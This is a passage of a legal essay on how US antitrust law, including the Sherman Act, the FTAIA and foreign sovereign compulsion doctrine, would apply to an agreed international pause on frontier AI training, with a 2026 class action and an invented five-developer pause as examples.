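# Foreign government orders, comity and treaties: how US antitrust law would treat an international limit on AI training

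## What is the legal problem with an AI pause agreed across borders?

A training limit is a rule or agreement that stops or slows the training of AI models above a stated size or capability, and a pause is a temporary training limit. Training is the stage at which a developer uses data and a great deal of computing power to create a new model. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable ("frontier") models, and they compete with one another for customers. An agreement between them to pause creates a legal problem because US courts are deeply suspicious of competitors who agree to hold back, and make no general exception for those who say they have a good reason.

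Even an agreement among American companies alone would face this antitrust problem. But the people who propose a pause mostly want it to cross borders, since a developer left outside could use the time to overtake the ones inside. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026), reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, considers a pause worthwhile only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stop on the same terms and each can verify that the others have stopped. Foreign participants complicate the legal question because some may be acting on their government's orders, and US courts have doctrines for cases in which a foreign government is behind the conduct. How much the participants would need those doctrines depends on what is legally wrong with the pause.

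### What counts as an agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main federal antitrust statute. Read literally, Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. That would outlaw much of ordinary commerce, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has interpreted it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. The two main things a plaintiff must prove are therefore that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

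The agreement can be unwritten, and a court may infer it from what the companies did, but parallel behaviour alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, because competitors watching the same market often do the same thing at the same time. If one developer halts a training run because its new model alarms its engineers, and a rival independently halts a week later for similar reasons, neither has violated Section 1.

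Each developer is free to pause on its own, but hardly anyone thinks this would achieve much. All of them might be better off if all slowed down, but each expects to lose ground if it slows alone. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every developer to suspend large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

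Supplying that confidence creates the legal exposure. Felstead shows this with a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers are notified and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to stop, and the antitrust risk is small. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when to pause. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test still cuts another company's output. In the strictest version, the developers make binding commitments to each other. This version is the most likely to hold but also the easiest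 to attack, because the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause credible are also a plaintiff's best evidence that the rivals agreed and on what terms.

### Why a promise not to train looks like a limit on output

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the outcome depends largely on which of two tests the court applies. Under the per se rule, the court condemns certain agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. Under the rule of reason, which is slow and expensive to litigate, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the stages of this test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition, and the defendant must then show a benefit to competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff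 can still win by showing that less restrictive means could have achieved the same benefit.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, but usually not agreements to limit output. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court grouped output limits between competitors with price-fixing as restraints so likely to be harmful that courts ordinarily condemn them per se. If all the sellers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers pay more or go without, much as they would if the sellers had fixed the price.

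A joint promise not to train models fits this description fairly well. A developer cannot sell a model it has not trained, so rivals who all stop training have in effect agreed that buyers will get nothing better than existing models for some months. The fit is imperfect because every participant can still sell its existing models to anyone, in any quantity and at any price. The pause restrains improvement, and courts have far less experience with agreements of that kind than with cartels that cut production. In an early American example from 1969, the Justice Department accused the big carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control equipment. The department has thus long regarded agreements to delay technology as a Section 1 matter, but the carmakers settled without a ruling on the merits, so the case leaves open which test a judge would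 have used.

*NCAA* gives the developers a little support. The Court stated the usual rule but declined to apply it, because college teams have to agree on some things for a football competition to exist. It judged the limit on televised games under the rule of reason instead, and still struck it down. Developers can build AI models without cooperating with rivals, so their case for the rule of reason is weaker than the colleges' was. A pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, and that an outside body monitors, would probably have a better chance of being judged under the rule of reason than a flat ban on large training runs.

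Even then the developers would need to show a benefit that courts recognize, and safety may not be one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not ask the courts to decide otherwise for its own trade. Felstead sketches the developers' best reply, which is that frontier AI is different in kind because the possible harms are catastrophic, diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. On this view, a court might treat a carefully monitored pause more charitably. The reply has some merit, but a badly designed bridge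 also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' defense. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the scale of the harm, and Felstead doubts that judges would accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring a civil suit to stop an unlawful agreement. It can also prosecute in the clearest cases, usually those under the per se rule, with fines for the companies and prison for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission does not enforce the Sherman Act directly but can challenge the same agreements under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most can also sue under their own state's antitrust law. Buyers and anyone else the agreement has injured in their "business or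 property" can sue for treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, and seek an injunction.

For a company deciding whether to join a pause, lawsuits by states and buyers are arguably a bigger worry than federal enforcement. A sympathetic administration can choose not to bring a case, but that choice does not bind state attorneys general, as Felstead notes, or private plaintiffs. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation would deter companies from safety agreements, even ones that a court might eventually uphold.

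The damages can also grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause made ten million American subscribers pay an extra two dollars a month for six months. They would lose $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. Each participant in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives a participant who pays no right to make the others contribute. This is harsh but roughly predictable in a purely American case. The American companies in an international case could end up paying for everyone if the foreign participants have a defence the Americans lack or keep nothing in the United States for a plaintiff to collect.

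### The pacing proposal and lawsuit of September 2026

The issue reached a court within a week of the industry's first open embrace of a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
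2. Frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

The first step raises few antitrust issues when a company takes it alone. The second is close to a textbook Section 1 problem, and the third involves foreign governments. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training, so the proposal is milder than a pause. But limiting the speed of improvement raises the same kind of objection as limiting training.

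Endorsements of Amodei's essay came the same day, the last of them nine hours after publication, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed early that afternoon that the frontier needed pacing. In the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work. Berkowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that a slowdown confined to democracies can last only as long as the American lead over Chinese projects, because after that the Chinese projects pull ahead. On that reasoning, how much the second step can achieve depends on the third.

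On 18 September four people filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues...*, gives the docket number as 3:26-cv-10693. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

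The plaintiffs argue that an agreed slowdown reduces the value subscribers get for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They complain that rivals put collective restraint in place of each company's own responsibility, and that no exemption or government order covered what the companies did. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. An objection to such requests would probably have failed, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together without violating the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs also do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, as The Next Web points out.

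The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They trace it to July 2026, when senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed in the days after Amodei's essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

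Lehane's remark looks the most useful to the plaintiffs, because it is evidence of contact between rivals and the rest is largely praise. But contact is lawful, and the plaintiffs still have to connect it to an understanding about pace. The posts of 12 September offer little evidence of one. "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to a date, a threshold or an amount of computing, and Berkowitz observed the next day that it remained to be seen whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant. Proving a loss will also be hard because the slowdown was six days old when the plaintiffs sued, although an injunction requires only a threatened loss.

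The press had reported no ruling in *Buist* by early December 2026. All four named defendants are American, and no reported filing raises a foreign government's order as a defence. A judgment could therefore settle much about whether rivals may slow AI development together, but still leave a Chinese or European developer unsure of its legal position.

### A pause with five participants

In an invented case, called the example pause, five developers agree that for six months they will not start any training run above a fixed amount of computing. A and B are American, and C is European. D is Chinese, and its government has published an order requiring it to take part. E is also Chinese, but it has received only an informal instruction. Officials have told its managers privately that they expect E to join, with no published rule or stated penalty. American subscribers sue all five developers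 under Section 1.

Much of what is disputed in *Buist* is not disputed here. The agreement is explicit, with a definite threshold and length, so the subscribers can prove it easily and will press for the per se rule. The five developers have made the same promise and done the same thing, but they can offer different defenses. D can show the court an official document, while E has only its managers' account of a conversation. A and B have no order from anyone, and C, whose home authorities enforce their own competition law, may be in much the same position as the Americans.

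A court would probably first decide whether the Sherman Act applies, since C, D and E may do all their training abroad. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA) sets how far the Sherman Act extends to conduct in foreign commerce, and a developer outside its limits needs no further defence. For those inside, the court would then consider whether a foreign government compelled the defendant to do what the subscribers complain of. D has an obvious argument that it was compelled, while E would find this much harder to argue. A defendant who loses on compulsion can still ask for comity abstention, in which a court, out of respect for another country's law and interests, dismisses a case it has power to hear. Finally, the court would consider whether the United States has itself authorised the pause, by executive action, treaty or statute. A and B have no foreign order to plead,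 so their defence depends almost entirely on that authorisation.

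## Does US antitrust law reach companies that train models abroad?

C, D and E in the example pause may do all their training outside the United States. In 1909, that would probably have defeated the American subscribers' case against them. Courts now look mainly at where the harm is felt, so a foreign developer with American customers can violate the Sherman Act even if it runs no computers in the United States. Whether a US court has jurisdiction over that developer, and whether anyone can make it pay, are separate questions.

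### From territory to effects

Both companies in the 1909 case were American. American Banana was preparing a plantation in Panama and refused to join United Fruit's scheme to control the banana trade, according to Quimbee's case summary, *American Banana Company v. United Fruit Company*. United Fruit then persuaded the Costa Rican government to interfere. American Banana sued under the Sherman Act and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule in *American Banana Company v. United Fruit Company* (1909) that only the law of the country where someone acts can make the act unlawful. Under that rule, only Chinese law would govern D's decision not to train a model in China.

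This suited cartels, since their members can meet anywhere. *Extraterritorial Lawmaking* (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2026) describes the 1945 *Alcoa* judgment as the turning point. Foreign aluminium producers, including a Canadian sister company of the American firm Alcoa, had set production quotas through a jointly owned Swiss company. The Supreme Court could not assemble a quorum, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided the case as the court of last resort. Judge Learned Hand held that the Sherman Act covers an agreement made abroad if the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. A ceiling on the computing used in training is fairly similar to a quota on aluminium.

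In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court endorsed the effects test, under which the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that is meant to produce a substantial effect in the United States and does produce one. London reinsurers, who insure other insurance companies, had allegedly agreed not to cover certain American liability risks. The Court found no conflict with British law that should stop the case. *Hartford Fire* resembles a pause on AI training more closely than most cartel cases do, because the reinsurers were accused of agreeing abroad not to sell something.

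Other countries have made similar claims. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the European Court of Justice applied European competition law to foreign producers who carried out a price-fixing agreement through sales in Europe. Brazil, China and India also regulate foreign firms' anticompetitive conduct, as Criddle and Fox-Decent note. The practice remains controversial because it lets one country govern conduct inside another. But without it, a country would have to rely on foreign governments to stop cartels that overcharge its citizens.

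### The 1982 statute, clause by clause

Congress passed the FTAIA partly to reassure exporters, some of whom believed that antitrust law stopped them from cooperating on sales abroad. Courts had also been using different tests for foreign conduct, and the U.S. House of Representatives (1982) wanted a single one. The text, as the U.S. Code (2011) prints it, is a general exclusion with a way back in:

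1. The Sherman Act does not apply to conduct involving trade with foreign nations. Import trade is not part of this exclusion, and neither is trade within the United States.
2. The Act applies again if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US domestic trade, on imports, or on the business of someone who exports from the United States.
3. That effect must also give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.
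4. If the only effect is on exports, the Act covers only injury to export business in the United States.

The treatment of imports matters most to a foreign developer with American customers. In their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission give the example of two foreign manufacturers who agree to raise their prices worldwide. If they sell into the United States, the agreement involves import commerce, even if it never mentions America and American sales are a small share of the total. The agencies treat shipping services closely tied to imports the same way, which suggests that an import need not be a physical object. But the challenged conduct must itself involve imports, so having some American customers does not bring everything a company does under US law.

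For conduct outside the import clause, the requirements that an effect be "substantial" and "reasonably foreseeable" are fairly easy to meet. The agencies set no minimum sum and do not require anyone to quantify the effect. An effect is foreseeable if a reasonable person making practical business judgments would expect it, whatever the conspirators had in mind. Most litigation has been about the word "direct" and the requirement that the effect give rise to the plaintiff's claim.

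The leading case on that last requirement arose from a worldwide vitamin cartel. *Roche wins final appeal point over price-fixing* (Halliday, 2005) reports that two members, Roche and BASF, pleaded guilty in 1999 and agreed to pay $725 million in fines. Buyers from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine then sued in the United States over vitamins they had bought elsewhere. They pointed out that the cartel had also raised American prices and so had given *someone* a Sherman Act claim, which was arguably all the statute required.

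The U.S. Supreme Court held in *F. Hoffman-La Roche Ltd. et al. v. Empagran S. A. et al* (2004) that when a cartel harms buyers both inside and outside the United States, and the foreign harm is independent of the American harm, the Sherman Act does not cover a claim based on the foreign harm alone. Justice Stephen Breyer's reason was respect for other countries. He saw no good case for replacing Canada's or Japan's judgment about how to protect its own customers, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024). The same article relays the legal scholar Ralf Michaels's objection that the plaintiffs came from countries without effective antitrust remedies, so the decision left them with no remedy. The objection to the result is strong, but it has not changed the law.

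In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court assumed that the harm abroad was independent of the harm in America. The buyers then argued that the two were connected because vitamins are easy to ship, so the cartel could keep prices high abroad only by keeping them high in America too. The appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 2005. According to a Department of Justice brief, a district court dismissed a similar theory because it showed only that the conspiracy could not have succeeded without its American effect. The plaintiff's loss must follow much more directly from that effect.

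### The split over "direct"

The regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about how close the link between foreign conduct and American harm must be. In *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that an effect is direct only if it follows as an "immediate consequence" of the defendant's conduct. An American seed company's agreement barred its Israeli partner from selling long-lasting tomato seeds in North America. The government argued that this made better winter tomatoes less likely to reach American shoppers. The court ruled 2–1 that a possible delay in innovation was too uncertain to be a direct effect.

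The Seventh Circuit took a broader view in a case about potash, a mineral used in fertilizer. American buyers alleged that seven producers with about 71% of world output had cut production together and raised prices at least sixfold between 2003 and 2008. One of them shut three mines in late 2005 and took 1.34 million tons off the market. The producers allegedly settled prices in Brazil, India and China first, then used them as benchmarks for American customers.

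Judge Diane Wood (2012), in *Minn-Chem, Incorporated, et al v. Agrium Incorporated, et al*, held for the full court that "direct" requires only a reasonably proximate causal link. The Ninth Circuit had required an immediate consequence, a definition it borrowed from a statute on the immunity of foreign states. That statute does not contain the words "substantial" and "foreseeable", but the FTAIA does, and Wood thought that also requiring immediacy made the test stricter than the text allows. The production cuts abroad therefore counted as a direct cause of higher American prices, and the suit could proceed. One defendant's lawyers report in *Minn-Chem, Inc. v. Agrium Inc. (Seventh Circuit; U.S. Supreme Court)* that they asked the Supreme Court to take the case and then settled it.

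Two years later the Second Circuit adopted the same reading in *Lotes v. Hon Hai Precision Industry*. Lotes, a Taiwanese maker of computer parts, complained that rivals were shutting it out of the market for USB 3.0 connectors. It still lost because no effect in the United States had caused its injury, as the law firm Finnegan explains. Any rise in US computer prices would have resulted from Lotes's exclusion, so it could not have caused that exclusion.

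Some defend the Ninth Circuit's reading, and *The Ftaia's "domestic Effects" Exception* urges other courts to adopt it. The Department of Justice favours the looser test but expects the two to give the same result in the vast majority of cases. That may well be true of price-fixing, since in 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld convictions for an agreement made in Asia to fix the prices of display panels that were built into products sold in America. A pause could easily be an exception because, like *LSL*, it involves delayed innovation. The *Buist* plaintiffs have already sued in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

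### Four users of AI models

Because of the pause, an American who subscribes to A's model may spend some months with a weaker one than A would otherwise have offered. A claim against A and B would concern domestic commerce, so the FTAIA would be irrelevant. It is harder to say whether the subscriber can also sue D, having never bought anything from it. There is a good argument that D's promise in China had a direct effect in America. If A, like Anthropic, sees little point in pausing unless foreign rivals do too, that promise is part of the reason A stopped in America. The agencies' guidelines give a similar example, in which two foreign mining companies that sell nothing in America cut their sales abroad, an American producer starts exporting to fill the gap, and American prices rise. The agencies regard that effect as direct. However, Wood left open whether a participant that makes no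 American sales violates Section 1 at all.

An American company that pays D for access to its model has a simpler case. The company's software sends requests to servers in China, and D charges for each one. Because the seller is foreign and the buyer is domestic, this is import commerce as Wood defines it, so the FTAIA does not apply and the company can rely on *Hartford Fire*. It must still show that the pause was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States. Wood readily inferred such intent in the potash case because the alleged cartel existed to raise profits. D would reply that the pause existed to prevent a catastrophe. I doubt this argument would succeed often, because the agreement is meant to make customers everywhere, including Americans, go without a more powerful model for a while.

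If the company buys access through an American cloud provider that resells D's model, it generally cannot recover damages from D under federal antitrust law, because *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977) limits them to direct purchasers. Many states allow indirect purchasers to sue.

Suppose next that E publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and an American user downloads and runs them for free. A free product can still be part of commerce. In 2024 a federal court held that Google had unlawfully monopolized internet search, which is free to users. But a user who paid nothing has no overcharge to recover, and E never promised anyone another model. A's paying subscribers may have a better claim. A stronger free model from E might have forced A to cut its prices, so they could be paying more because E didn't release one. That chain of effects runs from a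 training run in China to a published model, then to the American companies that host it, and then to A's prices. The Seventh Circuit might accept it as proximate cause, but it looks too uncertain under *LSL*.

Finally, suppose a subscriber in Germany sues A in California over the same weaker model. The subscriber probably loses, even though A is American, because A's sale to Germany is an export and the subscriber's loss occurred in Germany. *Empagran* requires the American harm to have caused the German one. The subscriber's best counter-argument is that A releases one model to the whole world, so the two harms are the same event, but they are still separate harms with a common cause. Terms of service that choose California law would not help much, as the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument about New York law in *Lotes*. The export clause would not help because it protects only people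 who export from the United States, such as an American firm that sells foreign customers software built on one of the paused models. The subscriber would do better to sue under European competition law.

These limits apply to private claims for damages. The Justice Department can prosecute or seek an injunction without showing a financial loss of its own, so it could challenge the whole pause based on its effects in the United States.

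### Proving the loss of a model nobody trained

The potash buyers could measure how much supply fell and compare prices before and after. A paused developer's subscribers would have to show what a model that was never built would have been able to do, when it would have come out and what it would have cost. Training runs sometimes produce weaker models than expected, and a developer may hold back a finished model for its own reasons. The earlier damages example assumed an extra two dollars a month, but in a real case the two sides would dispute that number.

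Since *Story Parchment v. Paterson Parchment Paper* (1931), the Supreme Court has allowed juries to estimate the amount of damage once the plaintiff proves with reasonable certainty that damage occurred. The Court reasoned that wrongdoers should not profit from uncertainty they created. The estimate must still be based on evidence, and in a class action the method of calculation must match the theory of harm (*Comcast v. Behrend*, 2013).

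The closest analogy is cases about delayed generic medicines. When a drug company pays a rival to postpone a cheaper generic, buyers can recover the difference between what they paid and what the generic would have cost. That difference is easier to estimate for a generic than for an untrained AI model, because the generic's composition is known and its price is fairly predictable. For AI, an economist might use the developers' own release schedules and forecasts, then estimate how much prices for a given level of ability had fallen after earlier releases. This could work for a training run that A had already planned and budgeted when it joined the pause, but would be much less convincing for a model that was only an idea.

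Timing also complicates the calculation of the subscribers' loss. A model that would have begun training in the first month of the pause might not have reached customers until after the pause ended, so the loss could start late. It could also last less than six months if the developers used the pause for research that made the next run faster. These uncertainties weaken the damages claim more than the case as a whole. A court can find a substantial effect without a precise figure, and an explicit agreement to withhold new models is fairly good evidence of such an effect.

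### Bringing a Chinese developer to court

Even if the Sherman Act covers what D did, the court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over D itself. Wood did not have to decide whether the court had it over the Russian and Belarusian potash companies. A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, but a court has that jurisdiction only where the company is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. D is at home in China, so the subscribers would have to show that D deliberately did business with the United States and that their claim arises from or relates to that business.

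In federal antitrust cases, many courts count a foreign company's contacts with the whole country when deciding whether they have personal jurisdiction, as the Ninth Circuit has since *Go-Video v. Akai Electric* (1989). This makes it easier to sue a company that sells across the United States without targeting any one state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), where contacts with the state mattered, a British manufacturer avoided a suit in New Jersey because it had targeted the American market generally and not that state. The Supreme Court may have loosened the federal limits further in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), which held that the Constitution restricts personal jurisdiction less tightly in federal courts than in state courts. *Fuld* concerned a terrorism statute that named the defendants, so it may not help antitrust plaintiffs as much.

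D, which sells access to American companies, would probably have to defend itself in a US court. E has a better chance of getting the case against it dismissed if all it did was post weights that anyone could download. But some courts, including the Second Circuit, also count what a co-conspirator did in the United States to advance the plan, so E could still have to defend itself because of what A and B did there.

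The subscribers must then formally deliver the lawsuit to D. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention and does not accept service by post, so the papers would normally go through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. If D has an American subsidiary that can accept papers on its behalf, the subscribers may avoid the wait.

D or E might not appear in court. The court could then enter a default judgment, taking the subscribers' factual allegations as true but still requiring proof of the amount of damages. Several circuits have treated the FTAIA as a limit on the court's own power, which a judge must check even if the defendant is absent. But the Second, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits treat it as part of the plaintiff's claim, so an absent developer may lose the chance to dispute the facts about effects on US commerce.

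### Collecting the money

A judgment against D is worth roughly as much as the assets the subscribers can collect from. In the United States, these could include D's bank accounts, money that American customers owe it, its shares in an American subsidiary and its US patents. If D expected to lose, it could move much of this out of the country, although leaving the American market entirely would be expensive. The subscribers could also try to enforce the judgment in a third country where D has assets, but courts there would apply their own rules, and some refuse to enforce treble damages.

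If E has no assets in the United States, the subscribers would need a Chinese court to enforce their judgment. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce a foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan did so for a California judgment in an ordinary commercial dispute. They can also refuse on grounds of sovereignty or public interest, and would have an obvious reason to do so if the judgment punished a Chinese company for joining a pause its own government wanted. The subscribers would more likely collect from A and B, each of which is liable for the whole amount.

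## When does a foreign government's order excuse an antitrust violation?

D's strongest defence against the American subscribers is likely to be its own government's order. Foreign sovereign compulsion is the defence that a foreign government required the defendant to do what the plaintiffs are suing over. US courts recognise it only within narrow limits, and the defendant has to prove it. D can easily prove that it received an order, but it must also show that the order required what Section 1 forbids.

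### Fairness and respect

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission give two reasons for the defence in their 2017 international guidelines. One is fairness to companies that are trying to obey every law that applies to them and need a predictable rule when two governments' commands conflict. The other is respect for foreign states. Congress passed the antitrust laws against a background of international law in which American authorities defer to the official acts of other governments.

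The two reasons for the defence, fairness to the company and respect for the foreign state, usually support the same result, but not always. If the aim is fairness, a judge should consider how much pressure the company was under and whether it welcomed the order. These facts matter less if the aim is to respect the foreign state, because a government can ban something without setting a penalty. Most disputes about the defence come from this difference.

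### Venezuela's oil ban

Judge Wright (1970), in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.*, found no earlier ruling that settled whether compulsion was a defence. Interamerican was a new company that refined cheap Venezuelan crude oil in Bayonne, New Jersey. It could import the oil free of tariffs and quotas as long as it exported the products or sold them as ship fuel in New York harbour. The first shipment arrived in January 1960, but in March Interamerican's supplier, a trading company called Amoco, said it could send no more because the Venezuelan government had forbidden sales of oil that would end up at Interamerican. The refinery closed in August. Interamerican sued Amoco and the oil producers behind it for treble damages, alleging that they had agreed to boycott it.

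The producers worked under concessions from the Venezuelan state. A government commission regularly reviewed their sales and could suspend their right to export oil. In early March 1960 it summoned two of the producers and told them that no more oil was to reach Interamerican. Officials objected to the low prices at which Interamerican could sell and to its likely markets in Canada and Europe. They also objected to one of its main shareholders, Miguel Moreno, who had been secretary of the junta that took power in a 1948 coup.

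Wright dismissed the suit without a trial, holding that genuine compulsion by a foreign government is a complete defence. When a country compels a trade practice, companies there have to obey, so their acts are in effect the government's. The Sherman Act applies only to people and companies. Without the defence, an American company that received such an order abroad would have to choose which country to do business in.

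Interamerican argued, reasonably, that the order was invalid under Venezuelan law. A Venezuelan lawyer swore that the minister had no power to ban sales to anyone, and that officials could issue binding orders only in writing and by publishing them in the official gazette, whereas the commission had given its order orally. Wright refused to consider whether the order was valid, because US courts do not judge the official acts of a foreign government in its own territory. A court could ask only whether an official had given the order. The evidence for that was strong. Executives of both producers described the order, the oil ministry's weekly bulletin reported the hearings, and Interamerican's own emissary had heard the minister say that the government opposed the sales.

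D can cite this judgment, but its position is weaker than the producers'. Interamerican had no direct evidence that the producers had agreed on anything, and asked the court to infer an agreement from the fact that they all refused to sell. The government's order explained those refusals, and the producers' eagerness to sell their surplus oil made a conspiracy even less likely. The subscribers suing over the example pause do not need the court to infer an agreement, because the five developers made one openly.

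### Permission and approval are not enough

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide Corp.* (1962) involved a company that worked for a foreign government but made its own choices. Continental Ore traded in vanadium, a metal used in steel alloys. Union Carbide and one other company controlled more than 90% of the American market, according to Quimbee's *Continental Ore Company v. Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation*. During the Second World War, the Canadian government made a Union Carbide subsidiary its exclusive purchasing agent for vanadium. Continental alleged that the subsidiary then shut it out of the Canadian market on Union Carbide's instructions, as part of a conspiracy to monopolize the American industry.

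The trial judge would not let Continental present this evidence. The Supreme Court held this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. It saw no sign that any Canadian official had told the subsidiary to stop buying from Continental. Canadian law let the subsidiary choose its suppliers but did not require it to discriminate against Continental. The Court did not decide whether Union Carbide had broken the law, but the ruling means that a company can't use a government appointment to excuse decisions the government left to the company.

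The Swiss watchmakers case, decided in New York later that year, concerned an industry-wide agreement that restricted exports of watch parts, among other things. Swiss law permitted the agreement. Judge Cashin held that it could still be a conspiracy under American law. He added, in a passage Wright quotes, that if Swiss law had required the defendants' conduct, "this court could indeed do nothing". In 1965, after Swiss objections, the court modified its order to allow acts that Swiss law required.

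Judge Weis of the Third Circuit drew on these cases to state a general rule in *Mannington Mills, Inc. v. Congoleum Corporation* (1979). Both companies made vinyl flooring in the United States. Congoleum held patents in about 26 foreign countries, and Mannington alleged that it had obtained them by fraud and used them to keep American competitors out of those markets. Only a government can grant a patent, as Congoleum argued, but the governments had not forced it to exclude Mannington. Under Weis's rule, the foreign order must be "basic and fundamental" to the conduct at issue. A government's mere approval is not enough, so a company that could legally have refused has no defence.

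Most forms of official support for a pause would fail this test. If C's home government praised the pause, subsidised it or sent an observer to the meetings, C could still legally refuse to take part. British law allowed what the London reinsurers did in *Hartford Fire*, and British policy favoured it, but that did not help them. American states can offer more protection, because a company that follows a state's clearly stated policy under the state's active supervision can escape antitrust liability even if the state didn't compel it to act.

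### The agencies' three conditions

The 2017 guidelines describe when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission will decline to bring a case because of foreign compulsion. They set three conditions:

1. The foreign government compelled the conduct, and refusing would have led to criminal or other severe penalties.
2. The company could carry out the compelled conduct entirely inside that government's territory.
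3. The government acted as a government and not as a business.

A formal statement from the foreign government that refusal would have brought such penalties can satisfy the first condition. The Department of Justice generally accepts such a statement if it explains in enough detail how the compulsion would work under foreign law. The Department may ask for more if the statement is ambiguous, self-contradictory or unsupported. The condition about acting as a government could matter if the Chinese state owned part of D. If officials approved the pause by voting the state's shares, they would probably be acting as investors, so D could not treat their votes as an order.

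The guidelines give a hypothetical case much like the example pause. The world market for a commodity is oversupplied, and officials in three countries urge their producers to cooperate in cutting output. One government then orders its producers to cut, with substantial penalties for disobedience. Producers in the other two countries agree among themselves to make similar cuts. The agencies would accept a compulsion defence only from the producers under orders, but they would consider comity before suing the others.

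The agencies' example seems to leave E exposed, but it does not settle whether D is protected. The producers under orders in the example obey their government, and the agencies do not describe them as promising anything to foreign rivals. D obeys its government but has also made an agreement with A and B, and the example does not cover a company that does both.

The guidelines are also of limited use to D because they describe how two federal agencies use their discretion and do not bind the subscribers, state attorneys general or a judge. They may also change. The agencies issued them on 13 January 2017 to replace a 1995 version, according to Morrison & Foerster's *DOJ and FTC Release Updated Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation*, and the Department of Justice still had a copy on its website in late 2025. But the agencies withdrew separate guidelines on collaboration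 between competitors in December 2024, so a developer would need to confirm that they still applied the international guidelines in December 2026.

### Can the company have asked for the order?

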